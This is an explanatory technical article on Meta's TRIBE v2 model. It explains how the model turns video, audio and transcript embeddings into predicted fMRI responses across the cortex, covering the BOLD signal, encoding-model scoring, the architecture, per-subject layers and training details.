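# TRIBE v2: how Meta's model predicts brain responses from video, audio and text embeddings

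## What does TRIBE v2 do, and what is an encoding model?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial neural network that predicts how a human brain responds to video, sound and speech. Specifically, it predicts what a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record as a person watched or listened. FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, built it as the successor to TRIBE, a 2025 model that won that year's Algonauts competition in predicting brain activity. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder". "Trimodal" refers to video, audio and text, and "encoder" refers to what neuroscientists call an encoding model, which takes a stimulus and predicts the brain activity it evokes.

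To predict how the brain responds to a one-minute film clip of two people talking, TRIBE v2 receives the video, the soundtrack and a transcript with the time of each word. Three existing AI models turn these into lists of numbers, with V-JEPA 2 handling the video, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 the sound and Llama 3.2 the words. Another network, trained on brain recordings, combines the lists and predicts one brain map for every second of the clip. Each map has a value for 20,484 points on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which comes to about 1.2 million values for the whole clip. A value is positive when the predicted signal is above that point's average over a scanning session and negative when it is below. The same method also predicts responses at 8,802 locations deeper in the brain, in structures such as the hippocampus.

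Meta announced the model on 26 March 2026. In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the company calls it "a digital twin of human neural activity" and advertises a 70-fold gain in resolution over similar models. "Digital twin" is a generous description of a model that predicts a scanner signal. Meta released the trained weights, the code, an interactive demo and a paper with the announcement, and the paper reached the preprint server arXiv in May. The weights and code have a CC BY-NC licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them with credit for non-commercial purposes.

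*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli et al., 2026) drew on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The researchers trained the main model on 25 of them, each of whom spent many hours in a scanner, and kept the other 695 for testing. Press coverage, including The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, incorrectly gives all 720 as the training set.

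### What the scanner records

fMRI follows neurons at one remove, through the blood. Active neurons use more oxygen. Nearby vessels respond by widening, and they overshoot, bringing in more oxygen than the neurons consume. A busy patch of cortex therefore ends up with less deoxygenated haemoglobin than before. Deoxygenated haemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal, so when there is less of it the signal rises. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Ogawa and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1990, in animal brain tissue, according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*.

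The fMRI signal is slow. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* reports that it peaks five to six seconds after a brief stimulus and takes 12 to 15 seconds to return to baseline. The responses to two lines of dialogue three seconds apart therefore overlap, and fMRI can't track neural activity from one millisecond to the next. To account for the delay, TRIBE v2 matches each stretch of fMRI with the stimulus from five seconds earlier.

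The signal is also weak. It usually changes by between 0.5% and 1.5%, which is small next to the noise from sources such as heartbeats, head movements and the scanner itself. In the primary visual cortex, the change can reach 5%. If a person watches the same scene twice, the two recordings will differ, sometimes by a lot. To estimate the typical response to a scene, researchers average over repeated viewings or over many people. The average over people is called the group response. Noise also limits how well a model can score, because no model can predict the part of a recording that would differ on another viewing. The best score a model can reach despite this noise is called the noise ceiling.

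How closely the BOLD signal tracks neural activity is a separate, unresolved question. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use alongside BOLD in 40 volunteers doing mental arithmetic. In regions where BOLD rose, the averages fit the textbook account: BOLD rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. In regions where BOLD fell, neither blood flow nor oxygen use changed measurably. In about 40% of the individual voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. TRIBE v2 is trained and tested on BOLD recordings, so even a perfect score would show only that it predicts blood oxygenation well, and whether a predicted rise reflects more neural activity would still depend on the region.

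### Voxels, vertices and parcels

A scan divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue typically a few millimetres across. A scanner of the common 3-tesla strength yields about 100,000 of them per brain. The cortex is a sheet that folds differently in each person, so to compare people, researchers project the voxel data onto a standard mesh of the cortical surface, whose points are called vertices. Banville and colleagues used a mesh called fsaverage5, which has 20,484 vertices, and gave each vertex the signal from within three millimetres of a point halfway through the thickness of the cortex. Each vertex then sits in roughly the same anatomical place in everyone, although regions with the same function, such as face-selective ones, may not line up exactly even when the folds do.

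Parcels are coarser. An atlas divides the cortex into patches, and researchers average the signal within each one. Averaging cancels some of the noise but loses any detail smaller than the patch. The first TRIBE predicted responses in 1,000 parcels.

### From stimulus to brain, and back

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, which means it takes features of a stimulus as input and predicts brain responses. It needs brain recordings for training, but only the clip to make a prediction. A decoding model starts from a brain recording and tries to recover what the person saw, heard or typed, which headlines describe as mind reading. Meta's laboratory also works on decoding, and in 2025 it reconstructed typed sentences from non-invasive brain recordings with up to 80% accuracy, according to The Decoder.

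Building a good encoding model depends mostly on choosing the right features. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a face in the left half of a frame shares few pixel values with the same face in the right half. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* recounts that researchers at first designed features by hand. For the early visual areas, they used Gabor wavelets, small striped patterns that pick out edges at a given place, angle and scale. For areas further along the visual pathway, they used labels for the objects and actions in view. Labelling was laborious. In one widely used film dataset, people had annotated every two seconds of footage.

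During the 2010s, features from trained neural networks began to replace earlier ones, first for images and later for speech and text. These networks represent their input internally as long lists of numbers called embeddings. Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, for instance, has 1,024 numbers per layer for each moment of sound. Researchers normally keep the network frozen, meaning they collect its embeddings for a stimulus without changing its weights. TRIBE v2 keeps all three of its source models frozen.

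Encoding models depend on the empirical finding that numbers from a language or video model correspond to blood flow in the brain, even though nobody trained the models to match it. A network that learns to fill in missing speech, or to predict what comes next in a text, has to capture a lot of information about its material, such as which sounds make up a word and what a sentence is about. The brain of someone following the same speech has to capture much of this too. Suppose a brain region responds strongly to faces, and some combination of a video model's numbers goes up whenever a face is on screen. A weighted sum of those numbers will then follow the region's activity, even if the two systems process faces differently. This correspondence does not show that the network works like a brain, and researchers interviewed for IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* warned against drawing that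 conclusion from similar outputs.

### The recipe before TRIBE

By the time of the first TRIBE, the field had a standard way to get from features to predictions. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, set it out as a tutorial. A person lies in the scanner and watches or listens to something. The researcher extracts features from the stimulus at each point in time, then makes several copies of them, each delayed by a different amount, for example 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The delays let the model discover for itself how slowly the blood responds at each location. For every voxel separately, the researcher then fits a weighted sum:

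predicted signal at time t = Σ w(j, d) · x(j, t − d)

Here x(j, t − d) is the value of feature j at d seconds before t, w(j, d) is the fitted weight, and the sum runs over all features and delays.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. An hour of scanning at one image every two seconds gives 1,800 measurements per voxel. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at five delays calls for 5,120 weights. With more unknowns than measurements, ordinary regression can reproduce the training hour perfectly, noise included, and then fail on the next film. Ridge regression keeps this in check with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

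Σ (measured − predicted)² + λ · Σ w²

where λ sets how heavily large weights count. A large λ pushes the weights towards zero and makes the model cautious; a small one lets it follow the training data closely. The researcher picks λ by trying several values on stretches of data left out of the fit. The final test uses recordings for stimuli that played no part in any of this.

### What the score means

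The usual measure in that test, and the one behind nearly every accuracy figure for TRIBE v2, is the Pearson correlation, r. For one location in one person's brain there are two curves over time, the predicted signal p and the measured signal m. With p̄ and m̄ as their averages,

r = Σ (p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[ Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (m − m̄)² ]

If the curves rise and fall in exact proportion, r is 1. If they have no linear relation, it is 0, and if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, it is −1. A prediction with every rise and fall in the right place but a tenth of the right size still scores 1, because r measures timing and relative shape, not the strength of the response.

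Squaring r gives the share of the variance in the measured signal that the prediction can account for, after the best possible rescaling. An r of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variance, and an r of 0.4 to 16%. If the signal typically differs from its average by 1 unit, always guessing the average gives a typical error of 1. A rescaled prediction with r = 0.2 reduces that error to 0.98 (the square root of 1 − 0.04), and one with r = 0.4 reduces it to 0.92.

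Those gains are small for forecasting a single second of one person's scan. But much of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict, so a raw r means little without the noise ceiling for the same data.

The TRIBE researchers compute r for each location and each person, then average the results to get the encoding score. Squaring this score understates the average share of variance explained. If half the cortex scored 0.4 and the other half 0, the encoding score would be 0.2. Squaring that gives 4%, but the true average would be 8%. The encoding score also doesn't show that the model predicts responses well in one half of the cortex and not at all in the other.

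### Three limits of the older models

*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the model to address three shortcomings in existing work. First, existing models used ridge regression, which assumes that brain responses are a weighted sum of the features in a network's embeddings. D'Ascoli and colleagues thought this linear assumption was probably false. Second, researchers typically trained a separate model for each person, so what a model learned from one brain couldn't improve predictions for another. Third, most models took only one kind of input. A model that receives only images cannot capture what hearing a voice adds to seeing a face, and the senses influence each other even in the primary sensory areas of the cortex.

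Not everyone considers the first two of these to be shortcomings. A linear model is easy to interpret because if a weighted sum of features predicts a voxel's response, the features already contained the relevant information, whereas a deep network placed in between may have computed it. Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider fitting one person at a time a strength, because each participant amounts to a complete replication of the study and the analysis can use that person's own anatomy without warping it onto a template. The drawback is that a model for one person can learn only from the hours that person spent in the scanner, and few volunteers spend many.

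Other groups had already overcome each of these limits separately. In *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) also name scarce data as the drawback of separate models, and present an encoder that trains on many people, datasets and scanners at once. It learns a description of every voxel and matches it against features of the image, but it takes only images. Some researchers had used recurrent networks, which are nonlinear, with one modality at a time. Others had taken embeddings from models that combine vision and language, but used a linear fit for the last step. D'Ascoli and colleagues claim only to be the first to combine these advances in a single nonlinear model that is trained on several people together and takes in video, sound and text.

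## How are video, sound and words turned into embeddings?

TRIBE v2 uses three pretrained networks to do much of the analysis of a film, and they produce embeddings at different rates. For example, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 produces 50 embeddings per second of sound, while Llama 3.2 produces one per spoken word. D'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) align all three sets of embeddings to a common grid with two points per second, so every half-second of the film has one video, one audio and one text embedding. The rest of TRIBE v2 works only with these embeddings.

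The three networks stay frozen during training, so they need to process each stimulus only once, and the researchers can store the embeddings and reuse them. Extracting the embeddings took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, while training TRIBE v2 on them took about a day on one.

### V-JEPA 2 and the picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network to fill in missing parts of videos. They used more than a million hours of internet footage and a million still images, without captions or labels.

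The procedure starts by cutting each clip into patches, small blocks that measure 16 by 16 pixels and span two frames. An encoder receives the clip with some of the patches missing and produces an embedding for each of the others. A second network, the predictor, takes these embeddings and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the embeddings of the missing patches. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

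‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

where x is the incomplete clip, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted over the missing patches only. Ē is a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of E's. Training never adjusts Ē directly. If it did, the encoder could end up giving every patch the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfect and the embeddings useless.

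Predicting embeddings instead of pixels affects what the network learns. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass. The exact position of each blade is unpredictable, yet a network trained to predict pixels is penalized for every misplaced blade. A network trained to predict embeddings can leave out such details and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. The resulting embeddings contain a lot of information about movement. A small classifier that Assran and colleagues trained on them identified the correct action in 77.3% of the clips in Something-Something v2, a standard test of motion understanding.

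TRIBE v2 uses the giant version of V-JEPA 2, which has about a billion weights. For each point on the half-second grid, the network receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds, or 16 per second. When a clip starts and there are no earlier frames, Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.video* repeats the opening frame, so the first embedding comes from 56 copies of that frame and eight later frames. The window then moves forward eight frames at a time, so neighbouring embeddings share 56 of their 64 frames. When the film cuts to a new scene, the old one takes four seconds to drop out of the embeddings completely.

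The network divides 64 frames of 256 by 256 pixels into 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 patches, and each layer represents every patch with 1,408 numbers. Storing all of these for an hour of film would take about 330 gigabytes per layer. D'Ascoli and colleagues instead average over the patches, so each layer produces one list of 1,408 numbers per half-second, or about 40 megabytes for the hour.

The average no longer shows where anything was in the image. That should matter most in the early visual areas, where each spot on the cortex responds to one small part of the visual field. If a viewer looks at the middle of the screen, a lamp on one side activates early visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere. Moving the lamp to the other side could leave the averaged embedding almost unchanged. D'Ascoli and colleagues expect lower accuracy in these areas for this reason. Keeping the positions would probably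 have solved only part of the problem, because people move their eyes during a film, so the image of the same lamp falls on different parts of the retina.

Averaging may also remove some of the information about movement. The classifier that scored 77.3% used the embeddings of the individual patches, so its score doesn't show how much of that information remains in the average.

### Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 and the soundtrack

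Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 also learned by filling gaps, in this case in speech recordings. Meta developed it for a speech translation system, and *SeamlessM4T* (2023) describes a training method that combines two tasks. Both tasks use codebooks, which are learned inventories of short sound units. In the contrastive task, the network picks the unit that belongs in a gap from a handful of candidates, while in masked prediction it picks from a whole codebook. Neither task needs transcribed recordings, which are expensive, and scarce for many languages.

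The network has 24 layers and about 600 million weights. Meta trained the original version on a million hours of speech in more than 143 languages, and the version in *Seamless* (2023) on 4.5 million hours of audio. A film's soundtrack also contains music, traffic and slamming doors. TRIBE v2 has no separate network for these sounds, so it depends on whatever the speech model captures about them.

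D'Ascoli and colleagues cut the soundtrack into 60-second chunks and feed each whole chunk into the audio model. Each layer of the model produces 50 embeddings per second, or 3,000 for a full chunk, and each embedding has 1,024 numbers. The researchers then resample the embeddings to two per second, or 120 per layer for a full chunk.

Because the network processes a chunk as a whole, each audio embedding can contain information from later in the chunk. The embedding for the tenth second may contain information about a scream at the fortieth, which a listener's brain can't respond to yet. The video and text embeddings draw only on what came before. A little look-ahead in the audio is harmless, since each fMRI measurement blends the responses to several seconds of sound. But the look-ahead makes the audio embeddings unsuitable for testing, for example, whether a brain region anticipates upcoming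 words. If they predicted the region's activity well, that could be because they already contained information about those words. Leaving out the audio would not fix this, because TRIBE v2's transformer also passes information from later time points to earlier ones.

### Llama 3.2 and the words

Llama-3.2-3B is a language model with about three billion weights. Meta trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. TRIBE v2 uses only the embeddings that the network computes before it makes each prediction.

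For each word in the transcript, Llama receives the word and up to 1,024 words before it, which is almost seven minutes of speech at 150 words per minute. D'Ascoli and colleagues keep only the embedding of the word itself, averaged over its tokens if Llama splits it into several. This embedding still depends on the context, so "left" gets different numbers in "the train has left" and "turn left". Later words have no influence, because Llama computes each token's embedding only from that token and the ones before it.

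Text embeddings reach further back than video or audio embeddings. A video embedding covers four seconds and an audio embedding at most 60, and the transformer works on windows of 100 seconds. If a character alludes to something another character said five minutes earlier, only the text embeddings can reflect the connection.

The researchers put the words on the half-second grid by adding up the embeddings of all the words that overlap each half-second. A word that crosses a boundary counts in full on both sides, and a half-second with no words gets zeros. Because they add the embeddings rather than average them, three short words tend to produce larger values than one long word. The text embeddings therefore reflect how fast someone is talking as well as what they are talking about.

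This step requires a start and end time for every word, which plain text doesn't have. When a user supplies only a text file, Meta's *TRIBE v2* software first turns it into speech and then transcribes the speech to get the timings. According to *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a documentation page for the encoding-model package Brain Encoding Response Generator, it uses gTTS for the voice and WhisperX for the transcript. Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023), in *WhisperX*, combined several existing methods to get accurate word times. Their system finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them at quiet moments into pieces of roughly 30 seconds. It transcribes the pieces with the Whisper speech recogniser, then uses a model of individual speech sounds to line up each word with the recording.

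A text file thus gives TRIBE v2 both audio and text embeddings, and the prediction is for a person hearing the text in a synthetic voice, not reading it. D'Ascoli and colleagues used this method on sentences from a rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) experiment, in which people read words that flash up one after another on a screen. The predicted response began in the primary auditory cortex. The synthetic voice also determines the pace and intonation, and any word that WhisperX mistranscribes goes into Llama with the error.

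### From layers to 1,152 numbers

Each of the three networks has dozens of layers, and each layer produces its own embeddings. Layers near the input tend to capture simple features, such as edges or pitch, while later layers tend to capture more abstract ones, such as objects or meanings. D'Ascoli and colleagues split each network's layers into groups and average the embeddings within each group to keep both kinds of information.

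The released model uses fewer simple features than this description suggests. An outside developer posted a converted copy of its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the heading *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*. The files include what appear to be the settings of Meta's training run, with layer boundaries at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. According to Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.base*, three boundaries define two groups. Here one group runs from halfway up the network to three-quarters of the way, and the other from there to the top, so the lower half isn't used. The folder for the training run has "half_depth" in its name, so the choice was probably deliberate. Leaving out the lower half is another reason to expect weaker predictions in early visual areas, which respond to simple features.

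The paper and the converted weights also disagree about the width of the embeddings, meaning how many numbers each one contains.

| Network | Width in the paper | Width in the converted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (text) | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 (audio) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| V-JEPA 2 Giant (video) | 1,280 | 1,408 |

The converted weights are almost certainly right, and the paper's figures are most likely a mistake. The README in Meta's repository lists the source models as Llama-3.2-3B, which has a width of 3,072, and the "giant" V-JEPA 2, which has a width of 1,408. The paper's figures fit smaller models from the same families: the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and the "huge" V-JEPA 2, which is one size below "giant". The discrepancy doesn't affect the later stages, because the next step reduces every modality to 384 numbers whatever its original width.

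In that step, TRIBE v2 lays the averages of the two layer groups end to end and passes them through a linear layer. For each modality m,

z_m(t) = W_m · [g₁(t), g₂(t)] + b_m

Here g₁(t) and g₂(t) are the two group averages at time t, W_m is a matrix of weights and b_m is a list of constants. The input has 6,144 numbers for text, 2,048 for audio and 2,816 for video. The output z_m(t) always has 384 numbers, each a different weighted sum of all the numbers in the input. TRIBE v2 then joins the three outputs into a list of 3 × 384 = 1,152 numbers.

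The matrices contain about 4.2 million weights in total and are the first part of the system that learns from brain recordings. V-JEPA 2 may represent many features of a scene that don't measurably affect the fMRI signal. Training can push the weights for these features towards zero and use the 384 dimensions for information that helps predict brain responses.

D'Ascoli and colleagues report that the linear layer is followed by layer normalisation, which rescales each list of 384 numbers to a standard average and spread. But *tribev2 0.0.2*, a third-party version of the model in the programming language Rust, has no normalisation after the linear layer when it uses the released weights. If that is correct, the larger values that come from fast speech reach the transformer without this rescaling, which would have evened out much of the difference.

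### Four seconds of film

Suppose that ten minutes into a film, a woman runs onto a station platform and a guard tells her, "The train has already left." The shot lasts four seconds, which is eight points on the grid. The guard starts speaking after 1.1 seconds and finishes after 2.65, with the words at these (invented) times:

| Half-second | Words that overlap with it |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.5 | none |
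| 0.5–1.0 | none |
| 1.0–1.5 | The, train |
| 1.5–2.0 | train, has, already |
| 2.0–2.5 | already, left |
| 2.5–3.0 | left |
| 3.0–3.5 | none |
| 3.5–4.0 | none |

The text embedding for the half-second from 1.5 to 2.0 is the sum of the embeddings for "train", "has" and "already". Four of the eight text embeddings contain only zeros.

The video and audio embeddings cover different stretches of time. The first video embedding draws on half a second of the platform and the three and a half seconds before it. Only the last one covers the platform alone. The audio embeddings come from a 60-second chunk that contains the shot, so even the one for the first half-second, before the guard speaks, may contain information about the sentence.

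With the widths from the released weights, the data have the following shapes at each step:

| Step | Video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 64 frames for each of 8 points | 4 seconds of a 60-second chunk | 5 words, each with up to 1,024 before it |
| Output of one layer | 8 × 8,192 patches × 1,408 | 200 × 1,024 | 5 × 3,072 |
| On the half-second grid | 8 × 1,408 | 8 × 1,024 | 8 × 3,072 |
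| Two layer groups, end to end | 8 × 2,816 | 8 × 2,048 | 8 × 6,144 |
| After the linear layer | 8 × 384 | 8 × 384 | 8 × 384 |

Joining the last row gives an 8 × 1,152 grid, or 9,216 numbers for the whole shot, down from 88,064 before the linear layer. The transformer receives this grid as part of a 100-second window of 200 rows, each with 1,152 numbers.

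## How does the model combine the embeddings and predict a brain response?

The rest of TRIBE v2 turns this grid of 200 half-seconds into 100 brain maps, one per second. The grid changes shape as it passes through the model:

| Step | Size of the result |
|---|---|
| Joined video, audio and text embeddings | 200 × 1,152 |
| Adding position embeddings | 200 × 1,152 |
| Eight transformer layers | 200 × 1,152 |
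| Averaging each pair of half-seconds | 100 × 1,152 |
| Final layer (cortex) | 100 × 20,484 |

The largest part of this stage is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as Llama. A transformer takes a sequence and updates each item using information from the others. The items are pieces of text in Llama and half-second segments of film in TRIBE v2.

### Keeping track of time

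A transformer's basic arithmetic doesn't depend on the order of the rows, so the order has to be encoded in the numbers themselves. D'Ascoli and colleagues do this by adding a position embedding, a list of 1,152 trainable numbers, to each row. The first half-second of every window gets one list, the next half-second gets another, and so on.

The released model also uses rotary position encoding, according to *tribev2 0.0.4*, a later version of the Rust copy of TRIBE v2. Just before the transformer compares two rows, this method rotates some of their numbers by an angle that grows with time, so the result depends on how far apart the rows are. This suits fMRI, where the fact that a door slammed six seconds ago matters much more than its row number in the window.

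The paper also describes adding a subject embedding, a trainable list of numbers for each person that would let the transformer process the same film differently for different viewers. It is off in the settings that Meta released with the weights, so the published transformer does the same calculation for everyone, and only the final layer accounts for differences between people.

### Attention between moments

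Suppose the shot of the station platform begins 40 seconds into a window, so that it fills rows 81 to 88. Row 84 is the half-second with the words "train", "has" and "already". To update this row, the transformer uses self-attention, which computes three shorter lists from every row: a query, a key and a value. The better row 84's query matches another row's key, the more of that row's value goes into the update. In symbols,

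a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √144) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √144)

update_i = Σ_j a(i, j) · v_j

Here q_i is the query of row i, k_j and v_j are the key and value of row j, and the sums run over all 200 rows. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The division in the first formula makes the weights a(i, j) add up to 1, so each update is a weighted average over the whole window. Each list has 144 numbers, and dividing by √144 keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Three matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and training on brain recordings adjusts these matrices.

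For row 84, it might help to spread the weight over the preceding few seconds, because each fMRI measurement blends the responses to several seconds of film. It might also help to favour rows that contain speech and skip the pauses. These are guesses, since D'Ascoli and colleagues do not report which patterns the trained model uses. A linear encoding model can also combine several delays, but it always gives the same weight to whatever happened four seconds ago. With attention, the weight can depend on what happened then and what is happening now.

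Each layer has eight attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their eight updates into a list of 8 × 144 = 1,152 numbers, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the row.

A feed-forward step then processes each row separately. It expands the row's 1,152 numbers to 4,608, applies a nonlinear function that brings strongly negative values close to zero, and reduces the result to 1,152 numbers. The layer adds this result to the row too. After eight such layers, row 84 still represents the same half-second, but its numbers can reflect anything in the window.

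### Where the modalities mix

Attention carries information from one moment to another, but it does not compare the picture with the soundtrack, because each row already contains both. Each row enters the transformer as 1,152 numbers, in three blocks of 384, one per modality. The matrices in the first layer take weighted sums across all three blocks, so after that a single number can depend on the picture, the sound and the words together.

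Giving each modality its own rows, 600 in total, would let attention link a particular word directly to a particular moment of video, but it would require nine times as many comparisons because every row attends to every row. TRIBE v2 can get a similar effect in two steps. An attention head can bring mostly the text numbers from an earlier row into the current one, and the feed-forward step can then combine them with the current row's video numbers.

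The feed-forward step also lets the model represent combinations that a weighted sum can't. In a linear model, the predicted response to a talking face is the response to the face plus the response to the voice. In TRIBE v2, one of the 4,608 intermediate numbers could be high only when both are present, so the model could predict the activity of a brain region whose response to a talking face is greater than the sum of its responses to the face and the voice alone.

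### A separate final layer for each person

After the last transformer layer, the model averages each pair of neighbouring half-seconds, which leaves one list of 1,152 numbers per second. This list is called the latent vector. The final layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights that belongs to one person:

ŷ_s(t) = h(t) · W_s + b_s

Here h(t) is the latent vector at second t, W_s is the 1,152 × 20,484 matrix for person s, and b_s is a list of constants. The result ŷ_s(t) is a predicted brain map with one value per vertex. D'Ascoli and colleagues call the set of personal matrices the subject block.

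Each vertex's prediction is thus a weighted sum of features, as in a traditional encoding model. A traditional model takes its features unchanged from a frozen network, while TRIBE v2 learns its 1,152 features from the brain recordings of 25 people. Suppose one feature rises whenever a face is on screen, and the vertices that respond to faces lie a centimetre further forward in one person than in another. The two people's final-layer matrices can give that feature a large weight at different vertices, while everything before the final layer stays the same.

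Sharing the transformer across viewers helped even when there were only four of them. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a separate model for each viewer in the first TRIBE study, the encoding score fell from 0.31 to 0.29.

This arrangement also limits what the model can capture about a person. If one viewer follows the dialogue and another watches the trains in the background, the transformer still gives both the same latent vector. Their matrices can reflect a lasting difference between their brains, such as a consistently stronger response to speech, but not changes in what each viewer notices from scene to scene.

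### The unseen-subject layer

Each of the 25 matrices is specific to one person in the training data, so D'Ascoli and colleagues added a 26th, the unseen-subject layer, for everyone else. They trained it with a method they call subject dropout. Each time the model processes a training example, there is a 10% chance that the latent vectors go through the unseen-subject layer instead of the person's own matrix. The target is still that person's recording.

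This pushes the shared matrix towards predicting the average. Suppose three people watch the same scene, and at one vertex their signals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.0. A layer that has no information about whose recording it must match has to predict the same value for all three. Predicting the mean, 0.5, gives the smallest sum of squared errors, 0.42. A prediction of 0.6 would match one person exactly but raise the sum to 0.45. The same applies at every vertex and every second, so the unseen-subject layer predicts something close to a group response.

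The "average" brain is based on a small group, and four people in the Courtois NeuroMod project supplied 269 of the 452 hours of fMRI in the training set. They watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films, and were the only participants who had video, sound and speech together. The average response to an ordinary film is therefore based mostly on those four. Meta's code includes a routine for weighting subjects, which could even out the differences in recording time, but the paper doesn't mention any such weighting.

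The unseen-subject layer trains on 10% of the examples, drawn from all 25 people. This is probably more than most people's own matrices get. If each person's share of the examples matches their share of the recording time, the matrix for each of the four Courtois participants trains on about 13% of the examples, and the matrix for each of the other people trains on only a few per cent.

### Training with missing inputs

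A podcast has no picture and a silent film has no sound. To prepare the model for such cases, D'Ascoli and colleagues randomly remove modalities during training. Each of the three has a 30% chance of being replaced with zeros. If all three would disappear at once, they draw again, so at least one always remains. This is modality dropout, and it works out as follows:

| Inputs that remain | Share of training examples |
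|---|---|
| All three | 35% |
| Two | 45% |
| One | 19% |

The model therefore can't rely on any single modality, because it often has to predict the brain response from the others alone. Without this step, it might have learned to predict the auditory cortex's response entirely from the audio embeddings, for example, and ignored the information in the transcript about when people are talking.

Other researchers have used this flexibility. *RABBiT* (2026) introduces a competing model for responses to speech and tests it against TRIBE v2 on recordings of people listening to stories, with the video input set to zero. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) sets audio and text to zero and adjusts an image to maximize the predicted activity in a chosen brain region.

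A video input of zeros is ambiguous, however, because it can mean that dropout removed the video or that there was none. If dropout removes the video from an episode of *Friends*, the recording still contains the visual cortex's response to the picture, whereas a participant listening to a podcast had no picture to see. The personal matrices can account for this difference because nobody took part in both studies. The unseen-subject layer can separate the two cases only through differences in the sound, so its prediction for a podcast may include some of the visual activity that usually accompanies similar sounds on television. Text has a related problem, since a stretch of film without dialogue also gives zeros.

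### The five-second offset

To allow for the delay in the BOLD signal, TRIBE v2 predicts the fMRI signal from second 0 to second 100 using the film from second −5 to second 95. The row for the moment when the guard says "train" lines up with the scan from five seconds later, when the response to the word should be near its peak. Attention could have learned this delay by looking ten rows back, but with the offset it only has to learn the deviations, such as regions that respond a little earlier or later.

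The fixed window probably makes the predictions less accurate near its edges. A response can take 15 seconds to fade, so the first scan in a window may still contain traces of events from 15 seconds earlier, but the window begins only five seconds before that scan. The text embeddings and some of the audio embeddings contain information from before the window, but the video embeddings reach back only four seconds further. The last scan already reflects events from three or four seconds before it, which the window leaves out. D'Ascoli and colleagues do not report how accuracy varies across the window.

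Meta's software shifts its predictions back by five seconds. The map for second 41 therefore shows the response to what is on screen at second 41, although a scanner would record that response at about second 46. Anyone who compares the maps with real recordings has to allow for this offset.

### What training minimises

The model starts with random weights in all its trainable parts. Training then adjusts them to reduce the mean squared error,

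L = (1 / TN) · Σ_t Σ_v (ŷ_v(t) − y_v(t))²

where ŷ_v(t) and y_v(t) are the predicted and measured signals at vertex v and second t. For one window, T is 100 seconds and N is 20,484 vertices, which gives about two million differences to square and average.

Before training, D'Ascoli and colleagues rescale the signal at each vertex to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each scanning session. Every vertex therefore counts equally, including those where the signal is mostly noise.

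Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so the best prediction for an unpredictable signal stays close to zero. If the predictions are ideal, the size of their fluctuations relative to the measured signal equals the correlation. At a vertex with r = 0.3, the predicted signal varies 0.3 times as much as the measured one. A bright patch on the brain maps may therefore mean that a region responds strongly to the scene, but it may also mean that the region is easy to predict. An equally strong but less predictable response would look paler.

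The researchers also remove slow trends from the recordings. fMRI signals drift during a session, partly for technical reasons, and in earlier experiments the model picked up on this drift. With a 100-second window, it could use the drift to raise its score in areas where it otherwise predicted little. Removing the trends lowered the scores considerably but made them a better measure of how well the model predicts responses to the film.

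### The training run

D'Ascoli and colleagues adjust the model's weights with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight. Training processes 16 windows at a time. The overall step size, or learning rate, rises to 0.0001 during the first tenth of training and then gradually falls.

Training lasts at most 15 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, the researchers compute the encoding score on films and stories kept out of training, and they stop if it has not improved for three epochs. This early stopping guards against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. There are few other safeguards against overfitting, and the loss does not penalize large weights as ridge regression does. The final layer may have less need for such a penalty because it has only 1,152 weights per vertex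 for each person, and even the participants with the least data spent an average of about six hours in the scanner, or some 22,000 one-second samples.

Early stopping slightly biases the encoding scores for the 25 known people, because the researchers computed those scores on the same held-out recordings they used to decide when to stop training. They had at most 15 epochs to choose from, so this can't have inflated the scores by much, and it doesn't affect the tests on the other 695 people.

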